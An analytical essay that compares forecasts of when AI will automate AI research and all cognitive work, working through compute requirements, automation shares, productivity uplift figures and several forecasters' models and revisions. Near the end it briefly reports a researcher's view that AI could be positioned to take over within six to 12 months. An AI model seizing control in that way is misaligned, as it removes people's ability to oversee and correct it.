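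A speed-up between nothing and 1.8 times is below the 2.3 times that the feedback calculation gives for a six-OOM gap. A narrower gap would require an even larger speed-up. So either AI passed 20 percent after the start of 2025, or the gap is wider than six OOMs, or partial automation helps research less than the low estimate implies. Davidson's random runs support this conclusion, because algorithms in them improve more than twice as fast as before when full automation is two years away. If Google's finding holds for the whole industry, a date in 2028 looks too early.

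### How many months the measured speed-up saves

The table below assumes 20 percent automation at the start of 2025 and growth of 1.08 OOMs a year until the end of 2026. From 2027, algorithms improve faster by the factor in the first column, while physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

| Speed-up of algorithms from 2027 | 4-OOM gap | 5-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | late 2028 | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
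| 1.3 times | mid-2028 | spring 2029 | early 2030 |
| 1.8 times | spring 2028 | end of 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 2.8 times | end of 2027 | mid-2028 | end of 2028 |

The last row shows what would happen if computing power didn't hold researchers back at all. The two rows above it are closer to the 2026 evidence, and in them the date comes two to 11 months earlier. The saving is larger when the remaining gap is larger. If full automation needs 1e36 effective FLOP, nine OOMs above a 2025 starting point, a speed-up of 1.8 times moves the date from 2033 to late 2031.

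A constant speed-up would probably save less than this, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If AI permanently raised the rate of research by a factor of 1.8, efficiency would end up about twice as high as otherwise, a gain of 0.3 OOMs, or three to four months of growth at 1.08 OOMs a year. Davidson based the estimate on much slower algorithmic progress than recent studies have measured, and faster progress would suggest higher returns and a larger saving. In either case, the date moves by years only if the uplift keeps rising. Anthropic's code figures suggest that it has been rising, but they cover less than two years.

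### What could hold the feedback back

Experiments are the most immediate bottleneck. AI can write the code for a new training method in minutes, but testing it on a large model may take thousands of chips for weeks. Whitfill and colleagues describe an extreme case in which experiments alone limit progress and better researchers would add nothing. In Greenblatt's more moderate formula, computing power is still almost as important as labour. Compute is currently tripling every year, which by the formula multiplies the effective input to research by 1.6 each year. If that growth slows around 2028, AI labour would have to make up the difference just to keep research at the same pace.

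Chips also limit the feedback, because a developer whose AI finds a better chip design still has to wait for a factory to produce it. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task, without additional machines or equipment, would make chip research about 100 times as productive but raise the economy's output only about sixfold. Both gains are large, but they come at the end of the transition from 20 percent to full automation.

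The third limit is the work that people still have to do. Anthropic expects human review of code to become a bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than engineers can check it. Choosing what to work on may remain a bottleneck for longer. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this kind of work well. If so, a lack of research judgement would slow the feedback but not stop it. Such limits seem to matter already, judging by Google's figure for code changes that still need people.

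*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research or a slower rise that levels off much earlier. It warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who thinks ideas are the scarce input can accept every figure from Anthropic and still expect little acceleration.

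### Mistaking AI research for the whole economy

The figures from AI companies cover only AI research, which may well reach 20 percent automation before the whole economy does. Davidson gave some reasons for this, and Toner and colleagues add that people who build a model know its strengths and weaknesses, often use it before the public can, and tend to adapt it to their own work. One employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made by hand.

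A forecaster who mistakes 20 percent automation of AI research for 20 percent automation of the economy may date full automation too early. Davidson guesses that AI could do 20 to 40 percent of AI research when the economy reaches 20 percent. There is no error if the research share is 20 percent at that point, but if it is 40 percent, AI research passed 20 percent earlier, by the amount of compute it takes to go from 20 to 40 percent. On the Full Takeoff Model's curve, that is 1.1 OOMs for a gap of four and 1.7 for a gap of six. The forecast date would then be too early by one to one and a half years if compute grows by 1.08 OOMs a year, or by two to three and a half years if it grows by 0.5.

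The start of 2026 is a reasonable guess for when AI research at Anthropic reached 20 percent automation, give or take perhaps a year. By Kwa's simplest formula, the company's 2.5-fold increase in code in late 2025 implies an uplift of 1.6. Under the boost formulas, that uplift means AI was doing between 14 and 37 percent of research tasks. At the start of 2025, code per engineer had barely begun to rise, so the share AI was doing was close to zero. The share it could readily have done was probably higher, because companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

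If a forecaster treats that as the 20 percent point for the economy, a four-OOM gap and growth of 1.08 OOMs a year put full automation in late 2029. If the economy reaches 20 percent 1.1 OOMs later, at about the start of 2027, the date is late 2030. The mistake makes a bigger difference if growth drops to 0.5 OOMs a year in 2028, because the two dates then become late 2031 and about the end of 2033.

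The time from 20 to 100 percent automation also depends on whether the percentage refers to the economy or to AI research. In Davidson's random runs, the median is 2.9 years for the economy but 4.3 years for research on algorithms and chips. The research period is longer because it begins earlier, when AI is weaker and helps less. If AI does 20 percent of AI research at the start of 2026, adding 4.3 years puts full automation of that research in spring 2030. Using the economy's 2.9 years by mistake would give late 2028.

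OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Even if it succeeds, AI would still have to learn the cognitive parts of nursing, plumbing and court work before full automation, and some of these may depend on data that no AI company has yet collected. Fully automated research might make this possible within months, but Davidson's model can't show whether it would because it leaves out training data.

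## Which forecasters used present automation to bring their dates forward?

Several forecasters have treated what AI can already do as evidence that full automation will come well before 2040, the date in the Full Takeoff Model's default run. None of them started from the claim that AI could do 20 percent of all cognitive work. They worked from the share of AI research that AI could do, which was sometimes very small, or from software projects that it had finished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, was early to try this kind of calculation, and three later forecasts give enough detail to compare with it:

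| Forecast | Automation at the time | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | 4 percent of AI research in 2024 | runaway AI progress | mid-2028 |
| Update of the Full Takeoff Model, early 2025 | 2.5 percent of AI research in late 2024 | all cognitive tasks | late 2028 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 25 to 50 percent of AI research in January 2026 | 99 percent of AI research | 2032 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | no percentage, judged from software work | AI worth more than people in AI research | early 2031 |

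The milestones differ, and only the early-2025 update dates the automation of all cognitive work.

### A requirement of 3e29 FLOP

When the Full Takeoff Model came out in 2023, Kokotajlo ran it with different inputs, lowering the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 3e29 effective FLOP. Kokotajlo also narrowed the gap from four orders of magnitude to two, in line with Davidson's view that a low requirement probably goes with a narrow gap. A third change doubled the effect of software research, so that each doubling of cumulative research produced 2.5 doublings of algorithmic efficiency instead of 1.25. With these inputs, the model projected that AI could do 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, with runaway progress in mid-2028.

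This calculation derived the automation shares, including the present one, from a median requirement of 3e29 that Kokotajlo was already using in 2021. The shares were therefore predictions, and the one for 2026 falls within the 14 to 37 percent implied by Anthropic's code figures for late 2025. The mid-2028 date can't be checked yet.

The compute figures have been less accurate. Kokotajlo's inputs, a requirement of 3e29 effective FLOP and a gap of two OOMs, put the economy's 20 percent point at 3e27. A run of 1e26 physical FLOP was equivalent to about that much at the start of 2025, so the inputs imply that runs of that size were roughly at the 20 percent point. The largest runs have probably grown by about two OOMs of effective compute since then. On the Full Takeoff Model's curve, AI should now be able to do at least three quarters of all cognitive tasks, which is hard to believe when people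 still have to guide most of the code changes at Google DeepMind. The requirement was probably too low, but the 2023 model also had effective compute growing much too slowly, and the two errors partly cancelled out in the figure for 2026.

### From 2.5 percent of AI research to late 2028

The early-2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model used present automation as an input. It estimated that companies could automate between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks with systems such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 2.5 percent as the central figure.

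The evidence was indirect. On RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, the best AI systems of late 2024 scored about as well as people given four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. With more time, people improved much more than AI. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed about how soon AI would automate much of their work, but agreed that software engineering would come first. The update also includes a check on the low end of the range. Since tasks are weighted by pay, 1 percent automation means a researcher who earns $500,000 a year would pay about $500 a month for AI tools. The author thought researchers would probably pay more.

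The update converted the automation share into a date using Davidson's estimate that AI needs two orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute to go from 1 to 20 percent, and another four to reach 100. AI at 2.5 percent is partway through the first two OOMs, so it needs about 5.3 more. With the best systems at about 1e27 effective FLOP, full automation would take 2e32, about 5,000 times less than Davidson's 1e36.

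The second change was faster growth. To make algorithms triple in efficiency each year without changing Davidson's returns of 1.25, the author had inputs to software research grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The money spent on training runs grew 2.5-fold a year. The two changes have these effects on the date of full automation:

| Growth of effective compute | Requirement of 1e36 | Requirement of 2e32 |
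|---|---|---|
| As in the 2023 model | 2040 | 2032 |
| Faster, from Epoch AI's data | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Someone who thinks present automation is not evidence about the requirement should keep the date of late 2034. Otherwise, the lower requirement brings the date forward another six years, or eight if growth stays slow, because developers would then need longer to cover the same 3.7 OOMs.

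The date is not very sensitive to the exact share. If AI could do 10 percent of AI research in late 2024 instead of 1 percent, the same curve lowers the requirement by about 1.5 OOMs, which brings the date forward by less than a year and a half at twelvefold annual growth. The update also applies a curve meant for the whole economy to a share of AI research tasks. If the economy's share was half as large, the low end of Davidson's guess, the requirement is about three times higher and the date is about five months later.

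The decision to keep the gap fixed and account for the whole surprise by lowering the requirement matters far more. With a requirement of 1e36, AI at 2.5 percent would have nine OOMs to go, instead of the 5.3 that Davidson's gap implies. If the forecaster splits the difference in the same proportions as for an early 20 percent point, the requirement falls only to about 8e33. That is 1.6 OOMs above the update's figure and adds about a year and a half, which puts full automation in spring 2030.

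The update's author thought it very likely that the AI of early 2025 fell short of 20 percent automation. Yet the two changes together moved the date of 20 percent automation in the economy from 2036 to 2026. A forecaster can therefore arrive at a date in the late 2020s without believing that AI could do close to a fifth of cognitive work in 2025.

### Three scenarios and their record

The author did not trust the simulation for year-by-year predictions. With the new inputs, the share of AI research that AI could do jumped to about 20 percent in 2025, which the author put down to the shape of the model's curve. For three scenarios the author used spreadsheets instead, with no help from AI until the last year before full automation:

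| Scenario | Share of AI research in late 2024 | Gap from 1 to 100 percent | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 percent | 4.5 OOMs | no slowdown | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5 percent | 6 OOMs | compute slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1 percent | 8 OOMs | compute slows to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms gain 1.5-fold | 2035 to 2036 |

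The author's average forecast for full automation was 2030. This was later than the central scenario because full automation could come only a few years before the central date, but could come after it by more.

The aggressive scenario has failed, since less than four weeks of 2026 remain and AI can't do all cognitive tasks. This rules out the combination of a 10 percent start, a narrow gap and undiminished growth, though any two of the three could still be right.

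In the central scenario, AI could do at least 10 percent of AI research by the end of 2025, at least 20 percent by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. The 2025 figure looks right, or slightly low for Anthropic. The author also expected revenue at the leading companies to grow three- to tenfold in 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold.

The scenario was less accurate about money, putting the cost of the data centres for training the best models of 2027 at about $10 billion. The author later conceded that they would very likely cost more. One reason is that a company's final training run may take only about 5 percent of its computing budget, so the run can look affordable when the total bill is not. This weakens the update's claim that developers could easily pay for the growth it assumed.

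The most useful test still to come is when AI starts to speed up research. In the central scenario, AI barely changes the pace of progress in 2026 and 2027, and the pace rises sharply only in 2028, once AI does more than 80 percent of AI research. If AI is already speeding up progress a good deal, then either it does a larger share of the research than in the scenario, or a given share speeds up progress more.

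### Why Kwa starts higher and finishes later

Kwa's model for METR has AI doing ten times as much of AI research as the early-2025 update, or more, at a date only about a year later. It nevertheless puts 99 percent automation of that research in the middle or second half of 2032. Most of the difference comes from the curve that links effective compute to automation. Kwa uses a logistic curve:

share automated = 1 ÷ (1 + (H ÷ E)^v)

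Here E is the effective compute of the best AI, H is the level at which AI can do half of AI research, and v sets how steep the curve is. The automated share rises fastest around the halfway point, then flattens as it approaches 100 percent, which it never reaches. Kwa reasons that once AI does most of the work, each further improvement automates a constant fraction of what is left.

Kwa guessed that going from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and with a start of 37.5 percent, the distances are:

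| Stretch of the curve | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 37.5 to 50 percent | 0.6 OOMs |
| 50 to 90 percent | 2.7 OOMs |
| 90 to 99 percent | 3.0 OOMs |
| 99 to 99.9 percent | 2.9 OOMs |

AI that can already do 37.5 percent of AI research still needs 6.3 OOMs to reach 99 percent, including nearly half of that to get from 90 to 99 percent. On the Full Takeoff Model's curve with a gap of four OOMs, going from 37.5 to 99 percent takes only about three OOMs. At Kwa's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, developers would cover three OOMs by the second half of 2028 and 6.3 by autumn 2031, so the choice of curve alone moves the date by about three years.

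Two other assumptions push Kwa's date back a little further. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year only until 2029 and then slows, and extra research labour has a small effect. In the model,

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (people ÷ (1 − share automated))^α × compute^ζ ÷ efficiency^β,

where α and ζ stand for how much labour and compute help, and β for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the middle of Kwa's ranges α is about 0.2. When automation rises from 37.5 to 90 percent, each person's effort goes about six times as far, but algorithms improve only one and a half times as fast.

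Kwa calls these assumptions deliberately conservative and spent about 15 hours on the exercise. The date depends most on β and on the steepness of the curve, and it falls after 2036 only if both have unfavourable values. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model gives superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or people slow it on purpose. That seems too confident, because it assumes that the logistic curve holds at every level of automation. Nobody has been able to test the curve against past data, because AI did so little of the work in AI research before 2025.

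There is another way to estimate the steepness, which uses the share at two dates. Suppose that AI could do 37.5 percent of AI research at the start of 2026, and that the odds, meaning the automated share divided by the rest, keep multiplying by the same factor each year. The date of 99 percent automation then depends on the share a year earlier:

| Share at the start of 2025 | Date of 99 percent |
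|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | mid-2027 |
| 10 percent | early 2029 |
| 20 percent | late 2031 |
| 25 percent | autumn 2034 |

A lower share in 2025 gives an earlier date, because AI must have improved faster to reach 37.5 percent by 2026. Kwa's date fits a share of about 20 percent at the start of 2025, but the early-2025 update assumed 2.5 percent. Someone who accepts both the update's 2.5 percent and Kwa's 37.5 percent should expect 99 percent automation of AI research in 2027. But both shares are guesses, and a small change to either moves the date by years.

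So far progress has been slightly ahead of Kwa's model. In the middle of the model's ranges, AI automates about 60 percent of AI research at the end of 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 2.5. Kwa's central estimate of Anthropic's uplift was already 2.5 in July. If the rest of the curve is right, that half-year lead moves the 2032 date about half a year earlier.

### What finished software projects did to Greenblatt's dates

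Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, didn't put a percentage on present automation. Greenblatt had moved the dates back in 2025 because of that year's evidence. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved the chance of fully automated AI research within three years. Greenblatt brought the dates forward in early 2026, explaining in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15 percent to just under 30.

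The main reason was AI's performance on work where it can easily check its own results, such as building a faster replacement for an existing program. AI writes a set of tests, tries something, sees which tests fail and tries again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt gave AI two software projects that would take people three to 30 years of work. After one or two hours of written guidance, it completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. The code was low quality, and the AI tended to stop too early.

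The AI did less well on an AI research task. Greenblatt asked it to improve something that experts had already optimised, and it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and at choosing which to spend time on. Greenblatt thinks that most AI research resembles this task more than the software projects, because experiments are expensive and their results need interpretation. AI's judgement also seems to improve more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks.

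For that reason the medians moved less than the software results alone might suggest. Greenblatt's median for "parity" in AI research is early 2031. Parity means that a company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing everyone who does the research. The median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all remote work is about three and a half years later, in 2034. Greenblatt's median for the wait between the two is shorter, about 1.75 years, because a few very slow cases push the 2034 median later.

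Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, was similarly surprised. In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year, and about a month later Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the software engineering forecasts much too conservative. According to Greenblatt, Cotra's median is early 2030 for AI research parity and mid-2032 for the wider work of making and improving AI, including manufacturing and construction.

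One of Greenblatt's dated predictions is close to coming true. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt predicted that AI would speed up research engineering at the leading companies by perhaps a factor of two by early 2027, and by spring 2026 Greenblatt estimated the speedup at about 1.75. Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas but take people years or decades. METR's usual tests can't confirm or refute this second prediction, because Greenblatt thinks AI can handle tasks about 20 times longer when they are this easy to check.

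### What a true fourfold uplift would mean

In April 2026 Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that dates should be radically earlier if the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff was real. A gain counted as fourfold if Anthropic would do as well with technical staff who had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt estimated that the gain on this measure was only about 1.55 times.

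| Milestone | Greenblatt's median | Median if the uplift were fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | 4 years away | 1.3 years away |
| Parity in AI research | 5 years away | 2.5 years away |

The dates in the last column are mid-2027 and late 2028. They change mainly because a fourfold uplift would mean that AI was much further along than Greenblatt had believed. Almost none of the change comes from faster progress after April.

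To turn uplift into a pace of progress, Greenblatt assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3.

A 1.55-fold productivity uplift makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, and a fourfold uplift makes it about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 5.3-fold uplift. Anthropic, however, estimates that doubling it would take about a 40-fold uplift, ten times what the company saw. If Anthropic is right, even very large productivity gains would do little to bring later milestones forward.

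### Kokotajlo's later forecasts

By 2025 Kokotajlo had stopped using the Full Takeoff Model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the team's single most likely year at publication, although their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project has since checked real events against the story and revised its forecasts every few months.

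AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the dates for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had seen faster progress in AI coding than they expected, both on METR's tests and in sales of Anthropic's Claude Code.

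In August the group put present automation directly into the calculation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reasoned that the part of the uplift above one should grow exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a needed uplift of 20. The part above one has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives spring 2028. Changing the first two inputs gives these dates:

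| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | spring 2029 | mid-2028 |
| 1.5 | autumn 2028 | early 2028 |
| 2 | spring 2028 | late 2027 |
| 4 | autumn 2027 | spring 2027 |

Halving the estimate of the present gain adds only one more doubling, so a forecaster who is unsure whether the uplift is 1.5 or 2 is unsure of the date by five months. The growth rate needs as much care. The rate in the faster column comes from surveys in which Anthropic staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, and it was adjusted because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. The AI Futures Project suspects that staff overestimate the gain, but argues that this wouldn't distort the doubling time much unless the overestimate had been growing. Staff could well have become more enthusiastic as the tools improved, in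 which case the true doubling time is longer. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

Epoch AI found that output per engineer in the public code for OpenAI's Codex tool rose through mid-2026, which independently supports the direction of the trend. The size of the gain is uncertain because Epoch AI relied on AI judges to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

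The August calculation gives a date only for coding. The group checked the result against two other methods, one based on METR's time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. That agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same few people chose the inputs for all three. Real events were running at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

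### The estimate that moved dates to 2027

In November the forecasts changed much more abruptly. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029.

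By Greenblatt's formula, a pace of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of about 3.7, very close to the fourfold gain that would have justified radically earlier dates under Greenblatt's condition. Counting 1.3 and 2.5 years from November instead of April gives early 2028 for coding and spring 2029 for parity in AI research. At the low end of METR's range, though, the uplift is about 1.7, little more than Greenblatt already assumed in the spring.

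If the 1.7 figure is right, the early-2025 update's central scenario was too slow in one respect, because it had AI barely affecting the pace of progress before 2028. Kwa's model would also be too slow. On Kwa's assumptions, an uplift of 3.7 corresponds to automating 73 percent of AI research, and the middle of the model's ranges doesn't reach that level until mid-2027.

One estimate for one company is limited evidence for changing so many forecasts by a year or more. Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration a month earlier, and the November update was released in a hurry, with a warning that its modelling might contain errors. The group's August assessment had also found that uplift was further behind *AI 2027* than most other measures. Its move from well behind to five months ahead within one quarter may partly reflect the switch from the group's own estimates to METR's.

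Other forecasters also brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could be in a position to take over within six to 12 months. Although many sceptics remain, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence for 2027 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which would bring full automation of cognitive work at the same time or soon after.

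The other forecasts need a further step to give a date for the whole economy. If AI research reaches parity in late 2027, and AI that matches top experts at nearly all remote work follows after Greenblatt's 1.75 years, that AI arrives in mid-2029. Greenblatt expects a shorter wait if parity comes early, so 2028 is also possible. Both dates are close to late 2028, which the early-2025 update reached from a present share of 2.5 percent.

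## Which forecasters used the limits of present automation to push their dates back?

Davidson's 2023 forecast already included an upper limit on what existing AI could do. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Davidson counted $500 billion a year as 1 percent of cognitive tasks, so those estimates meant AI was doing between 0.02 and 0.2 percent of them. Davidson wasn't sure how reliable the estimates were, and AI can add more to output than it earns in sales, but to reach 1 percent it would have had to add five times the highest estimate.

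Davidson also judged that even a 300-fold increase in effective compute, to 1e27 FLOP, would not be enough for 20 percent automation.

### What the 1 percent limit did to the simulations

Davidson enforced the 1 percent limit, and a similar limit of 5 percent for research and development, by redrawing every input to the random runs except the requirement for full automation. On the model's curve, 1 percent automation lies below the requirement by about 1.47 times the gap, so a run met the 1 percent limit only if

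gap in OOMs < OOMs from the largest existing run to the requirement ÷ 1.47.

Starting from 3e24 FLOP, that allows these gaps:

| Requirement for full automation | Widest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 1e28 | 2.4 OOMs |
| 1e31 | 4.4 OOMs |
| 1e33 | 5.8 OOMs |
| 1e36 | 7.8 OOMs |

Davidson considered gaps from one to eight orders of magnitude, so the limit hardly affected runs with a high requirement. It mostly removed wide gaps from runs with a low requirement, which is why the median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

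With a requirement of 1e36, narrowing the gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 raises the 20 percent point from 1e32 to 5e32 effective FLOP. At half an OOM a year, AI reaches that point 1.4 years later but then takes 6.6 years to reach full automation instead of eight. Under the simple rule, the two changes cancel out and the full-automation date stays the same. In the full simulation, that date moves somewhat later because AI starts helping with research later. So someone who learns that AI can do very little today should expect a later start and a faster transition, with only a modest delay to full automation.

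In the online model's default run, AI doesn't reach 1 percent automation until around 2029, which now looks several years too late. The early-2025 update put automation of AI research tasks at 2.5 percent in late 2024, which by Davidson's rule of thumb means at least 1.25 percent of tasks in the whole economy.

Market figures would have understated the extent of automation. At Davidson's rate, Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in spring 2026 corresponds to automating 0.06 percent of cognitive tasks, even though AI was writing most of the company's code at the time.

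A sceptic can still apply Davidson's test to the AI of late 2026. If effective compute has grown by two OOMs since o1, the best systems are at about 1e29. Suppose they can readily automate at most 5 percent of cognitive work. On the same curve, that limits the gap as follows:

| Requirement | Widest gap | Full automation at 1.08 OOMs a year | At 0.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e31 | 1.5 OOMs | late 2028 | start of 2031 |
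| 1e33 | 2.9 OOMs | autumn 2030 | start of 2035 |
| 1e36 | 5.2 OOMs | mid-2033 | start of 2041 |

A low estimate of present automation is therefore compatible with full automation in 2028, if the requirement is low and the last 95 percent is automated quickly. To get a late date, a sceptic also has to argue for a high requirement or slow growth.

Davidson also adjusted the simulation results by hand, because the simulation leaves out the time companies need to put AI to work in research, reassign staff and gather training data. Davidson expected these delays to make the transition from 20 percent to full automation roughly 30 percent longer in general, but also raised the chance of a sudden jump that finishes it within a year. The median stayed at three years, while the 80th percentile rose from 7.6 years to ten.

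Davidson has since moved towards earlier dates. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responded to METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Davidson wrote that if the estimate is right, AI is already accelerating AI research far more than expected and is also improving faster, so full automation of that research is closer than Davidson had thought.

### The AI Futures Project's slower model

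In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind its *AI 2027* scenario. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

A small change in that assumption can move a date a long way. Suppose full coding automation would take five years of unaided human research, and the extra speed from AI doubles every year. If AI makes research 25 percent faster today, full automation arrives in 2.8 years. If AI makes research only 5 percent faster today, it takes four years, because the extra speed grows from a lower starting level.

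The forecasters' personal dates moved less than the model's, and much of the movement came before December. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table subtracts a year and a half from those medians because the group moved them that much earlier in April 2026.

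| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The clearest example is Lifland, who pushed the forecast back in July 2025, citing corrections to the old model and "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools had made some programmers slower. By November, Lifland had added two more years based on the new model's early results.

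Several newspapers overstated the change by comparing 2027, previously the group's single most likely year, with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was 2028 when the scenario came out, so the delay by January 2026 was between two and three years. Some reports also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's inputs.

Lifland's median date for coding was a year and a half later than the new model's, to allow for possible mistakes in the model. For expert-level AI, Lifland's median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's help with chip research and with the wider economy.

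In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared the group's old scenario with events and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

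The dates began to move earlier again in April, when the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo's figure fell from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an AI able to automate coding would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but he reduced this to one-year tasks after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

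By August, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was November 2027, two years earlier than his median at the start of the year. Lifland's was January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. They disagreed much more about how late it might come. Kokotajlo gave a one in ten chance of a date after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance to a date after October 2070.

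The November revision reversed the rest of the delay. Lifland and colleagues now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's estimate contradicted the assumption behind the December delay. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's figures. A forecast that can move by years in both directions within 12 months, largely because of one hard-to-measure quantity, should have a wide margin of error.

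### Erdil's case for 2045

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used AI's small economic effect to argue for much later dates. Erdil expected AI to automate all remote work in about 20 years, around 2045, and gave a 30 percent chance that this would happen within ten. Automating remote work is less than full automation in Davidson's sense, which also covers the thinking done by plumbers and nurses.

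Erdil objects that people who expect AI to do all remote work within a few years are extrapolating from a vague impression of how clever it has become. No test measures how close AI is to that point. Revenue at least measures something real, and Erdil chose Nvidia's because the company reports it every quarter and sells chips to most of the industry.

Erdil next estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which produces a quarter of world output. This suggests a world total of about $30 trillion, which Erdil reduced to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same factor each year, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion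 each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. Erdil chose a curve between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent with each doubling.

Erdil maintains that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a wait of several decades. The arithmetic doesn't quite support that. The following times assume that revenue starts at $100 billion and that the first doubling takes a year:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time to reach $20 trillion |
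|---|---|
| none | 7.6 years |
| 10 percent | 11 years |
| 20 percent | 18 years |
| 30 percent | 33 years |
| 50 percent (a straight line) | about 200 years |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so the case for several decades depends on a fairly severe slowdown. Erdil's evidence for a severe slowdown is mostly historical. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and reached $800 billion in 2000, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since.

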